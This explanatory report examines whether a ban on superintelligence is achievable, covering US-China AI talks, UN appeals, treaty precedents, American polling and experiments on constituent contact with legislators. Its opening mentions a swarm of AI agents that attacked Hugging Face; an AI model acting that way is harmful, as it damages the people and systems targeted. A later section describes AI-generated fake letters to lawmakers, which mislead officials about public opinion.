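Xi came to Washington on a state visit from 23 to 25 September. Chinese and American officials had just held their first dialogue on AI, as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During the visit, the governments agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, the Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported in *Urgent* (2026). The White House said the leaders had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. Both leaders had rebuffed the American executives' calls to slow down, according to Al Jazeera's *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026).

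The incident channel could matter a great deal if a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face got into Chinese systems, because Beijing might otherwise mistake it for an American attack. But according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), neither government had said publicly by mid-November who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

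Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This goes further than Xi's November 2024 understanding with President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions no military agreement, only Xi's more general appeal for the two countries to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control. Trump warned at the talks that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

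Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. Bessent said the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories had to keep their lead because this was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

He is probably right that the two fit together, so the agreements are weak evidence about the prospects for a ban. Neither government has given up any capability. Small agreements can still lead to larger ones. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, a few months after the Cuban missile crisis, and agreed to end most nuclear tests that same summer. Trump and Xi are due to meet once more this year, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. But *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech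 disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a relationship in which farm goods are much easier to discuss than AI chips.

### Would China sign?

Chinese officials sound much more willing than American ones. Xi's phrase about human control goes back at least to the Global AI Governance Initiative, which he launched in October 2023. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, with Shanghai as a possible headquarters. Some leading Chinese scientists share the campaigners' fears. In Beijing in March 2024, Turing Award winner Andrew Yao joined Bengio and others in proposing red lines against AI that copies or improves itself without human approval.

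None of these official proposals would stop anyone from building superintelligence. China mostly asks for access. At the UN Security Council in September, its ambassador, Fu Cong, said all countries should be free to choose their AI technology and warned against "digital hegemony", according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). He wanted countries to promote open-source models, which is China's own approach. Promoting open-source models would be difficult to combine with a ban, because a company can't take back a model's weights once it has published them, and anyone can train the model further.

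Chinese companies are also pursuing general AI. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said that it is the company's goal. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, said in September 2025 that the ultimate goal is superintelligence. The Chinese government could stop them more easily than Washington could stop OpenAI, since it faces no independent courts and no elections, but so far it has apparently chosen not to.

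The table above suggests that China should be easier to persuade than the United States, because a country that expects to lose a race gains from calling it off. With those payoffs, even a government that saw no risk of catastrophe would prefer a mutual halt if it put its chance of winning below 40%. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American technological lead among the drawbacks of their own draft, and that loss would presumably benefit China.

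China may find MIRI's draft hard to accept because a halt that leaves existing models in use would preserve whatever advantage the best American ones confer. For years China refused to negotiate limits on its nuclear weapons because the American arsenal was so much larger. The draft would also let inspectors into Chinese data centres while American officials are openly using chip controls to keep China behind. Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that the inspectors would help choose the next targets for those controls.

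It is unclear whether China would sign a ban. Its government has never had to decide, because the United States has not offered one. An American offer would be an easy way to find out whether the Chinese government, which talks about keeping AI under human control, would also agree to stop developing general AI.

### The appeal to the United Nations

France convened the Security Council meeting on 23 September. Bengio, Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, spoke. Altman said, "We could lose control of the future to AI." The Associated Press described the executives as pleading with the UN to control the technology they were building.

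Their requests were more modest than their warnings. Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and wanted systems for evaluating frontier models and verifying their capabilities (Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026)). Altman asked for common standards and rapid reporting of incidents. He also said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe, which is very close to FLI's conditional prohibition.

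Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied that worries about control were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to create new global governance. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) contrasted this with China's call for shared global governance. Before the General Assembly, the leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries had urged binding safety measures for advanced AI, but Roytburg reports that the United States and China both abstained, which narrows the contrast between them. Either can also veto a Security Council resolution.

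The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* called for an international agreement by the end of 2026. As of early December governments had not reached one, and with the Miami summit as the last big meeting of the year, they will almost certainly miss the deadline. The closest thing to a red line is the understanding on military decisions that Bessent described, which overlaps with one of the call's examples, AI control over nuclear launches. Governments have agreed nothing on self-improvement, the example that its organisers meant to cover superintelligence.

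### Two treaties on dangerous technology

Supporters of a ban often point out that rivals have agreed to limit dangerous technology before. The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is the most encouraging example. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries would have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but nine have them today.

The treaty was easier to verify because a bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and producing either takes large plants that are hard to hide. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, uses thresholds of 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium. Inspectors can weigh these materials and notice when some are missing. The system has sometimes failed. Iraq hid a weapons programme from inspectors until 1991, and North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003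 and tested a bomb three years later.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also had the support of both superpowers. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts in 1967, during the Cold War, because neither wanted more countries to have the bomb. The treaty does not require the five recognised nuclear powers to give up their weapons, only to negotiate disarmament in good faith. A similar AI agreement would stop other countries from building general AI but let the United States and China continue, so it would not slow the race between them.

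The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 required more of the great powers, since it bans a whole class of weapons for everyone, but they had little to lose by agreeing. President Nixon had already ended the American offensive programme in 1969, when his advisers saw little military use for biological weapons in a country with nuclear weapons. The convention has no inspectors. A government that suspects a violation can complain to the Security Council, where the accused government may have a veto.

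The Soviet Union helped draft the Biological Weapons Convention, signed it and then secretly expanded its own weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow did not admit to the programme until 1992. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist who defected that year, said he had believed the Americans were cheating too. Without verification, each side could assume the other was cheating, and the side that did cheat could feel justified.

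| | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a violator needs | Uranium or plutonium from large plants | Microbes and a laboratory | Thousands of specialised chips, but fewer each year |
| Can someone copy the result cheaply? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Who checks | An international agency | Nobody | Nobody yet |
| What the treaty's leading powers had to give up | Nothing they already had | Weapons they thought they could do without | The technology they are competing for |

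AI is currently closer to nuclear weapons than to biology in how easily inspectors could detect it. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only ASML in the Netherlands can build. But unlike the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb, the computing needed for a given AI capability has been falling sixfold every year. If that continues, AI will become more like biology within a few years, because a small laboratory could do what now takes a data centre.

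China is also trying to build its own chip industry. According to Bessent, Chinese companies have ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chips they can buy with a licence, and are probably many years behind in making their own. If China succeeds, other countries could no longer enforce a ban by cutting off its chip supply, though inspectors could still monitor the Chinese supply chain if Beijing let them in.

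An AI ban differs politically from both treaties because it would require the two leading powers to give up what they most want, while the treaties required their sponsors to give up little. The closest nuclear precedent is the series of limits that the Soviet Union and the United States placed on their own missiles, starting in 1972, a decade after the Cuban crisis frightened both governments. The attack on Hugging Face has not frightened Trump or Xi to a comparable degree.

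### Could other countries go first?

Some campaigners, such as Browne in Britain and ControlAI in Canada, would rather not wait for the United States and China. Middle powers have some leverage, mostly in the chip industry. The most advanced chips need Dutch machines, German mirrors, Japanese chemicals and South Korean memory. The Netherlands has already kept the best machines made by ASML, a Dutch company, out of China, which shows that a medium-sized country can deny them to a much larger one.

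However, the Dutch did so at American urging, and would find it harder to do the same to the United States. ASML makes the light source for those machines in San Diego, so Washington could retaliate by cutting off the supply. Taiwan and South Korea depend on the United States for their defence. An embargo would also work slowly, because Nvidia has already sold millions of chips at least as powerful as an H100, and by the estimate given earlier, about 26,000 H100s can perform a training run of 10^26 operations in 90 days.

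The European Union can use access to its market of about 450 million people as leverage. Its AI Act already places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, the same figure as in the Sanders and Casar pause. The EU could go further and exclude any company developing superintelligence anywhere in the world. Losing European customers would hurt, but perhaps not enough to stop a company that expects superintelligence to be worth trillions.

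Few of these governments want a ban. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has promised to make "AI for good" the main focus of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, and wants a single set of global principles and standards. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, told the General Assembly that countries could compete, cooperate or slow down, and that he preferred cooperation. Smaller states negotiated a landmine treaty in 1997 without the United States, Russia or China, but an AI ban without those countries would offer less protection. Countries that reject the landmine treaty endanger mainly the places where they lay mines, while an uncontrollable superintelligence built in any country would endanger everybody.

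A ban could avoid giving anyone the lead if it took effect only once the United States and China had both joined. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has a similar condition. It can't enter into force until 44 named countries ratify it, and it is still not in force after three decades, in part because the United States and China haven't ratified it. Its supporters nevertheless built a worldwide network of about 300 monitoring stations, which detected all six North Korean tests between 2006 and 2017. Middle powers could likewise develop inspection methods for AI and train inspectors now, so that a later American president and a willing Chinese government would not have to start from scratch.

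## How much support does a ban have, and what do legislators hear of it?

A later president or Congress would find a ban easier to support if voters clearly wanted one. Polls from 2025 and 2026 show that most Americans think AI is moving too fast and want stricter rules. Their support for a ban depends heavily on which other options the poll offers.

### From "regulate" to "ban"

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025, shortly before it released its call for a prohibition. According to its report *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* (2025), 64% felt that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, and only 5% supported the current fast, unregulated development. Transformer reported that the 64% consisted of 30% who thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI and 34% who would allow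 it after confirmation that it can be controlled and made safe. The 30% therefore supported something like the permanent ban in the Sanders and Casar bill, and the full 64% supported at least the conditional prohibition in FLI's statement.

In a fuller analysis of the survey, the Future of Life Institute (2025) reported that nearly three-quarters of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until safety is proven. Those shares total well over 100%, so at least a third of the sample supported both. Many people evidently don't separate the two policies as sharply as campaigners do.

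In September 2026, Data for Progress, a polling firm that works mostly for progressive causes, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders and Casar proposal. It found 68% in favour and 25% against, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026). Support was 72% among Democrats, 70% among independents and 63% among Republicans. But the poll asked about the pause and the permanent ban together, so voters could not support only the pause. Since only 30% had answered "never" in FLI's poll a year earlier, the pause probably attracted many of the supporters.

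Later that month the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette asked 1,000 registered voters about superintelligent AI, which it defined as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. *US Voters Are Opposed to Superintelligent AI* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% opposed companies building it and 61% believed humans would keep little or no control over it. Someone can oppose a product without wanting to imprison the people who make it, so 58% is probably an upper limit on support for a criminal ban among those voters.

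The best evidence on how wording affects support for a ban comes from the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey in which 1,007 likely voters chose between pairs of policies on 10 and 11 June. When the alternative was no regulation, 63% chose a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe, and 17% chose no regulation. When the alternative was mandatory safety and security standards, 21% chose the same kind of ban and 66% chose the standards. Support for a ban was thus two-thirds lower when voters could choose a milder form of protection. Support for banning local data centres also fell, from 57% to 38%, when the alternative included rules.

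Yet in the same survey 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control, which is close to FLI's prohibition. The format may explain part of the difference, since people tend to agree with statements read to them, especially when the statement mentions no drawback, while the paired questions attached an objection to each policy. Voters may also think that mandatory standards would stop an uncontrollable system. Supporters of a ban doubt that any regulator could do this, but the question didn't include that doubt. A campaigner can fairly say that most voters want proof of control first, but it would be misleading to say that most prefer a ban to regulation.

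Pollsters in autumn 2026 mostly asked about speed and regulation. AP-NORC, a partnership of the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September, with a margin of sampling error of 2.9 percentage points. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". This sample deserves more trust than most because AP-NORC draws it from a panel recruited at random, whereas the AI Policy Institute used online panels that anyone can join. People who think AI is developing too fast may still disagree about what the government should do. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

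Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found that 59% of respondents favour strict regulation because of AI's risks and 25% favour minimal regulation to promote innovation. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% favour independent safety standards for AI companies.

| What people supported or believed | Poll | Result |
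|---|---|---|
| Independent safety standards | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | 86% |
| Strict regulation, against minimal regulation | Rutgers, August 2026 | 59% to 25% |
| AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC, September 2026 | 64% |
| An immediate pause until safety is proven | Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | Just under two-thirds |
| A pause plus a permanent ban on superintelligence | Data for Progress, September 2026 | 68% to 25% |
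| A temporary ban, against no regulation | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 63% to 17% |
| A temporary ban, against mandatory standards | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 21% to 66% |
| Never developing superhuman AI | Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | 30% |

Support stays near two-thirds as the policies get stricter, from "too fast" to the Sanders and Casar proposal. It drops sharply only when respondents can choose standards instead or when the ban is permanent. Congress also has milder bills before it, such as the AI Kill Switch Act. A legislator who votes for one of those and ignores the ban is doing roughly what most voters chose in June.

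Several of these pollsters or their clients have a stake in the results. FLI campaigns for a prohibition, and the AI Policy Institute's paired questions supported the conclusion it prefers, that voters want standards. None of the questions described the less attractive parts of a ban, such as international inspectors, 20-year sentences or restrictions on research. Opponents would bring these up, and support would probably fall.

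### Has the alarm of 2026 moved opinion?

Polls show no sign of a large rise in the share of Americans who think AI is advancing too quickly, even after the summer's incidents, though differences in question wording could hide a small one. In February, before any of those incidents, 63% of adults held this view, according to the Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). Another 19% thought the pace was about right, 2% thought it was too slow, and 16% were not sure. YouGov (2026) reported 71% for "too fast" in early May. Gold's *The public wants a say in AI development* (Semafor, 2026) described a mid-September survey in which only half of voters gave that answer. AP-NORC reported 64% two weeks later.

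Even so, Americans may have become more negative about AI. The share who told Rutgers they were angry about it rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (Lange, 2026) reports a September Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 39% thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% a month earlier, while 11% thought the effect was positive and half gave neither answer.

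A gap between the parties may also be opening. In YouGov's poll at the end of May, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) gives AP-NORC figures of 76% and 54% for late September, which widens the gap from 5 points to 22. Some of this could come from the change of pollster, but President Trump spent much of September arguing against a slowdown, and partisans often follow their leaders on subjects they haven't thought about much. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats were confident that AI would act in the public interest, compared with 45% of Republicans. If Republican concern keeps falling, campaigners will find it harder to present a ban as bipartisan.

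### Would anyone vote on it?

Salience, or how much an issue matters to voters compared with others, is harder to measure than support. Many respondents will call an issue urgent if a pollster asks about it on its own. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that in a May Fox News poll, 40% of registered voters said it was extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and 37% said it was very urgent. Respondents didn't have to weigh AI against prices, health care or war to answer that question. They do have to weigh issues against each other when Gallup asks Americans to name the country's most important problem in their own words, and through 2025 only about 1% or fewer named anything to do with advancing technology. That share may well have risen since.

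Even among AI issues, superintelligence is only one of several public concerns. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who spoke to the Associated Press, brought up *The Terminator*, but his first concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. Data centres have probably influenced elections more than either human control of AI or job losses. Common Dreams says the issue is dominating the 2026 election season, and credits it in part for William Lawrence's victory in a Democratic primary for a House seat in Michigan.

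Voters who do care have no obvious party to reward. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither.

A legislator can lose votes by siding with the majority if the minority cares more about the issue. Suppose 68% of voters support a ban and 25% oppose it, as in the Data for Progress poll, but only 3% of supporters would change their vote over it, compared with 12% of opponents, some of whom work in the industry or own its shares. Supporting the ban would then gain the legislator about 2% of the electorate and lose 3%. The switching rates are invented, but the example shows why a legislator wants to know how strongly people feel as well as how many agree. Polls are a poor guide to strength of feeling, while a call at least shows that the caller thought the subject was worth a few minutes.

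### Legislators often misjudge their voters

National polls also don't show a member of Congress what her own district thinks, and politicians are bad at guessing. In *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, David Broockman and Christopher Skovron (2018) analysed surveys in which 3,765 American state politicians estimated how many of their constituents supported particular policies on nine issues, including abortion, gun control and same-sex marriage. They compared these guesses with estimates of actual opinion in each district. Politicians in both parties thought their constituents were more conservative than they really were, and Republicans' errors were much larger.

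Their preferred explanation is that Republican citizens were especially likely to contact legislators in those years, particularly Republican legislators. A politician who judged her district by her mail would therefore have thought it more conservative than it was. Their evidence for this explanation is weaker than their evidence for the errors, because they could not experimentally change which people politicians heard from. Later research found a similar rightward error among politicians in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland, so American mail can't be the whole explanation.

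Congressional staff are no better at judging public opinion. In *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (2019), Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes reported a 2016 survey of about a hundred senior aides on five issues, including the minimum wage and limits on carbon emissions. About nine in ten Americans favoured background checks for gun buyers, but 92% of the aides underestimated support in their own state or district. Aides who relied more on business and conservative groups for information misjudged constituents' opinions more, and aides also tended to assume that constituents agreed with them. Only about one in ten of the aides approached took part, so the exact figures are uncertain, but nearly all respondents underestimated support for background checks, so the low response rate is unlikely to explain that error.

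None of these researchers asked about AI. If the same pattern holds there, the offices that meet AI companies most often will underestimate support for regulating those companies. Ted Cruz and other senators who dismiss the warnings as a sales pitch may also assume that their voters share that view.

Sending legislators polls may not correct their misperceptions of public opinion. In *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among American Elected Officials* (2021), Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter invited 2,346 legislators to look at a website showing opinion in their own districts. Despite repeated reminders, only 11% did, and those who looked were no more accurate about their constituents' opinions afterwards. A national poll in a press release will probably do worse, since a legislator can suppose that her own district is different.

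Congressional offices do seem to notice contact from constituents. For *Constituency Representation in Congress* (2010), the political scientist Kristina Miler conducted more than 80 interviews with House members and senior staff. She asked which groups in the district had a stake in particular health and natural resources policies, and compared the answers with who lived there. Offices named only a few of the groups concerned. They were more likely to think of those that contacted the office or gave money to the campaign, and legislators were then more likely to act for the groups they had in mind. Groups with the most at stake may also be the most likely to write, so contact may not explain all of the difference. Still, her interviews suggest that a few dozen callers may lead an office to think of people worried about superintelligence as constituents with a stake in AI policy, when it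 previously thought only of groups such as a chipmaker and a chamber of commerce.

### What happens to a call

A constituent who calls a House office with one of the campaigns' scripts will usually reach an intern or a staff assistant, often one of the youngest people in the office. A House member can employ at most 18 permanent full-time staff, divided between Washington and the district, to serve about 760,000 people. Outside office hours, calls go to voicemail, and staff must later listen to the messages and type up the contents. When a controversy fills the mailbox, callers may not get through.

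The person who answers asks for a name and a postal code or street address, mainly to check that the caller lives in the district. House districts often split postal codes, so a full address is safer. Most offices count only their own constituents. They may refer other callers to the callers' own representatives, or take the message without counting it. Someone in Boston who calls fifty offices about the Sanders and Casar bill will therefore probably be counted three times, once in the House and once by each Massachusetts senator. British and Canadian MPs treat other members' constituents in much the same way.

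Next, the staff member records the call in the office's correspondence software, typically as a name, an address, a subject and a position for or against. Much of what the caller said is lost, so "I have two small children and I'm frightened" becomes one more entry under a subject heading. An intern may file a call about superintelligence under "technology", together with complaints about data centres and children's phones, and the weekly total will then show only that people are unhappy about technology. Callers can make this less likely by giving a bill number.

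If the caller wants a reply, a junior aide called a legislative correspondent looks for a letter the office has already approved on the subject. If there isn't one, the correspondent drafts it and a more senior aide checks it. An early call about an unfamiliar bill can therefore make staff find out what the bill says and what the member thinks of it, which the fiftieth call can't do, though the reply may still be polite and vague.

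The totals go into a report, commonly weekly, for the chief of staff, the legislative director and often the member. It lists the subjects that drew the most contact and how opinion on each was divided. Offices vary a lot in how carefully they count, and no rule requires them to count at all. Some members read a selection of letters themselves, while others hear only that the office has had many calls.

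An office's call report reflects only a tiny fraction of the people who support a ban. A district of 760,000 people has roughly 590,000 adults. If 68% of them support a ban, that is about 400,000 people. If one in 10,000 of those supporters calls in a given week, the report shows 40 calls, which may be fewer than the office received about a local post office. But 40 people can organise that many calls by themselves, and 40 may look like a lot on a subject that nobody else calls about.

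### Visits, letters and form emails

The Congressional Management Foundation, a non-profit that advises congressional offices, has repeatedly asked staff which kinds of contact matter. For *Communicating with Congress* (2011), it surveyed about 260 staff on how much each kind might influence a member who had not yet firmly decided. Nearly all said a constituent's visit would have at least some influence. Close to nine in ten said the same of phone calls and of individually written letters and emails. About half said so of form emails, in which many people send the same text.

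Visits stood out even more when counting only the staff who expected "a lot" of influence from each type of contact. Almost half of staff gave that answer for visits, about one in five for individual letters and emails, about one in seven for calls, and hardly any for form emails. By this ranking, a personal email has at least as much influence as a call, although campaigners often tell supporters that calls are better.

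These are reports by staff, and nobody measured what the members then did. Staff have a reason to say that constituents matter, because denying it would look bad, and "some" influence could mean anything from a moment's thought to a changed vote. The question also assumed that the member was undecided. Broockman, Hertel-Fernandez and their co-authors found that politicians and their aides misjudge what constituents think, and aides may also misjudge what influences their boss. Experiments that compare legislators who received calls with those who did not are better evidence of an effect on votes.

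The ranking of personal messages above copied ones is more believable than the percentages, because it fits how much effort each takes. A visit takes a constituent half a day, while a form email takes a few seconds. The ban campaigns' online tools mostly reduce that effort, so a supporter who signs a Resistbot letter by text message is sending roughly what staff value least. Editing the first paragraph of a template would take a few minutes and might move the message into a category that staff value more.

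### Mail that nobody wrote

Staff also discount form emails because many doubt they are authentic. In the foundation's surveys, about half of the staff believed that most identical messages were sent without the knowledge or approval of the constituents named on them.

They had some reason to. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telecoms, asked for comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. The New York attorney general's office reported in *Fake Comments* (2021) that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies produced 8.5 million of them and also sent about half a million letters to Congress in the names of people who had not agreed. One college student submitted more than 7 million comments against the repeal under invented names.

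Those fakes were fairly easy to spot because so many used the same text. Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner of Cornell University tested whether AI would remove that clue. *The Potential Impact of Emerging Technologies on Democratic Representation* (2023) describes their experiment, in which they sent about 32,000 emails to some 7,100 American state legislators in 2020. Students wrote some of the emails, and GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest language model, wrote the rest. The emails covered six subjects, including guns, health care and policing, and took both left-wing and right-wing positions.

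Kreps and Kriner counted replies, reasoning that an office would not spend time answering a message it thought was fake. Legislators answered roughly one email in six, and the reply rate for machine-written letters was less than two percentage points lower than for human-written ones. A reply is an imperfect measure, since a busy office may answer a suspicious letter out of caution or ignore a sincere one, and it doesn't show whether the letter changed anyone's mind. But the small difference shows that offices could rarely tell the two kinds of letter apart, or rarely tried to.

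GPT-3, now obsolete, needed examples from the students to imitate and sometimes went off topic. A model of late 2026 can write as a retired nurse from a particular town, mention the local hospital and make each letter different. At $10 per million tokens (the word fragments by which companies charge), ten thousand letters of 300 words would cost about $40. Real names and addresses are harder to get, though many American states sell lists of registered voters to campaigns.

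In 2025, the air-quality agency for the Los Angeles area received more than 20,000 emails opposing a plan to phase out gas appliances, the *Los Angeles Times* reported. The emails were sent through a platform that advertises its use of AI. When the agency contacted a few of the people named as senders, some said they had not sent them.

A machine-written letter can still express the sender's real opinion. Many people who are nervous about writing to a politician now ask a chatbot for help, and their opinions count as much as anyone's. Offices care whether a real constituent chose to send the message, and good prose no longer helps to show that. The difference between individual and form emails, which mattered so much to staff in 2010, may therefore be disappearing. Offices will probably respond by trusting all email less, which would hurt a volunteer campaign more than it would hurt a company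 that can send a lobbyist in person.

Phone calls are also losing their advantage, because software can now hold a convincing conversation. Visits remain hard to fake. To check letters, an office can call a few of the senders, as the Los Angeles agency did. If a fifth of a thousand letters are fake, calling ten senders at random has an 89% chance of finding at least one fake (1 − 0.8¹⁰), provided they answer.

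## Do calls change how legislators vote?

Researchers have tested whether contacting legislators changes their votes by comparing American state legislators who received messages with similar legislators who didn't. In the two best-known experiments, the messages seemed to win a surprising number of votes. However, the bills concerned smoking and school bullying, and both were about to come to a vote. Winning votes in Congress for a ban on superintelligence would be much harder.

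### Why ordinary comparisons mislead

Suppose 100 legislators vote on a bill. Of the 50 who received calls in favour, 40 voted yes, compared with 20 of the 50 who received no calls. Support was twice as high among the legislators who were called (80% against 40%), but the calls may not have changed any votes, because callers may have phoned legislators who already planned to vote yes.

People tend to contact legislators who already agree with them. *Mobilising support when the stakes are high* (Turnbull-Dugarte, Townsley and colleagues) cites Broockman and Ryan (2016), who found that citizens are more likely to contact legislators of their own party. Few people call about a bill stuck in committee. They call when the news reports that a vote is coming, and by then the bill's sponsors have usually gathered a good deal of support, so calls and support rise together even if the calls have no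 effect.

The bias can also make calls look less effective than they are. An experienced campaign sends its callers to members who are undecided or opposed. Those members will probably vote yes less often than the rest, so someone who compared the two groups might conclude that calls make legislators less likely to vote yes.

Adjusting for party and past votes helps, but no data set records what a member privately intends to do. Researchers can solve this problem by drawing lots to decide which legislators a campaign will target, which makes the two groups alike on average, even in their private intentions. Any later difference in their votes must come from the messages or from chance, and researchers can calculate how large a difference chance alone is likely to produce.

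### Emails in New Hampshire

In an experiment published in 2009, Daniel Bergan of Michigan State University worked with Clean Air Works for New Hampshire, a coalition that wanted smoke-free workplaces. He randomly divided 120 of the state's 424 legislators into a target group and a control group. The coalition's email software let it direct supporters' messages only to the target group (Magee 2020, *Experiments in Advocacy*). Bergan (2023) recalls in *Seeking Policy Impact?* that the emails raised support on critical votes by an estimated 20 percentage points.

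The targeted legislators received only about three emails each, according to *Writing Your Representatives*, a review of the evidence on the Effective Altruism Forum. Three emails about one bill may have been more than most members usually received, which could help explain how so few could change a fifth of the votes. A member of the New Hampshire House represents only about 3,000 people, earns $100 a year and has no personal staff.

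The estimate is also imprecise. If each group had 60 legislators and about half of them voted yes, the 95% margin of error would be

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 60 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 60) ≈ 0.18,

or 18 percentage points. The true effect could then plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 38 points. (Adjusting for party and similar characteristics would narrow this somewhat.) Small experiments also tend to exaggerate. With an 18-point margin, only an estimate above 18 counts as statistically significant, meaning that luck alone would rarely produce it. If emails really moved 8% of the votes, a researcher would get a significant result only when luck more than doubled the estimate. Journals prefer significant results, so the true figure is probably below 20.

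### Phone calls in Michigan

In 2011 Bergan and his colleague Richard Cole tested calls on a larger scale, including all 148 members of the Michigan legislature. The School-Community Health Alliance of Michigan was campaigning for Matt's Safe School Law, which would require every public school to adopt a policy against bullying. Before randomly assigning legislators to groups, Bergan and Cole sorted them by party, chamber, sponsorship of the bill and several other characteristics so that the groups would be closely matched.

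A consulting firm then phoned constituents of the targeted legislators, read them a short description of the bill and asked whether they would tell their legislator to support it. It connected those who agreed to the legislator's office. The callers were real constituents, but most would probably never have called unprompted, much like people who read out a script from 5 Calls.

Bergan reports that targeted legislators were 11–12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill on final passage. The bill passed easily, by 88 to 18 in the House and 35 to 2 in the Senate, so most of the legislators who got no calls must have supported it too. If a quarter of the members were in the control group, a rough 95% range for the effect is about zero to 25 points. As in New Hampshire, there is fairly good evidence that the messages had some effect, but much weaker evidence of how large it was.

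Bergan and Cole also varied the number of calls, aiming for 22, 33 or 65 per targeted legislator over two weeks. They found that more calls did not increase the effect. It was slightly smaller in the group with 65, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Bergan's explanation is that state legislators rarely hear from constituents about most bills, so even a handful of calls can have an effect.

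That is plausible, but the experiment was too small to show it. With about 37 legislators in each group, the margin of error on a comparison between two groups would be around 14 points, so 65 calls could have been much more effective than 22 without the experiment detecting it. No one tested the effect of two calls or 1,000 either. Even so, the result suggests that a campaign with a limited number of callers should probably spread them over many districts.

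The calls seemed to work about equally well on Democrats and Republicans, and in safe and competitive districts. The groups were small, so this is only weak evidence that a bipartisan campaign would work as well with one party as with the other.

A later experiment by Yan (2020) comes close to repeating the test. According to *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023), Yan found that a phone call from an interest group's own staff did not make state legislators more likely to support its bill, but found some evidence that calls from constituents did.

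### Telling legislators what their districts think

A caller implies that people in the district care about a bill. Butler and Nickerson (2011), in *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, instead gave legislators survey results showing what their districts thought. They polled 10,690 people in New Mexico about the governor's spending proposals for a special session in summer 2008, then sent a random half of the state's legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the rest to vote in line with local opinion.

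The figures may have worked better than Kalla and Porter's website on district opinion because legislators received them directly and were about to vote on the same proposals.

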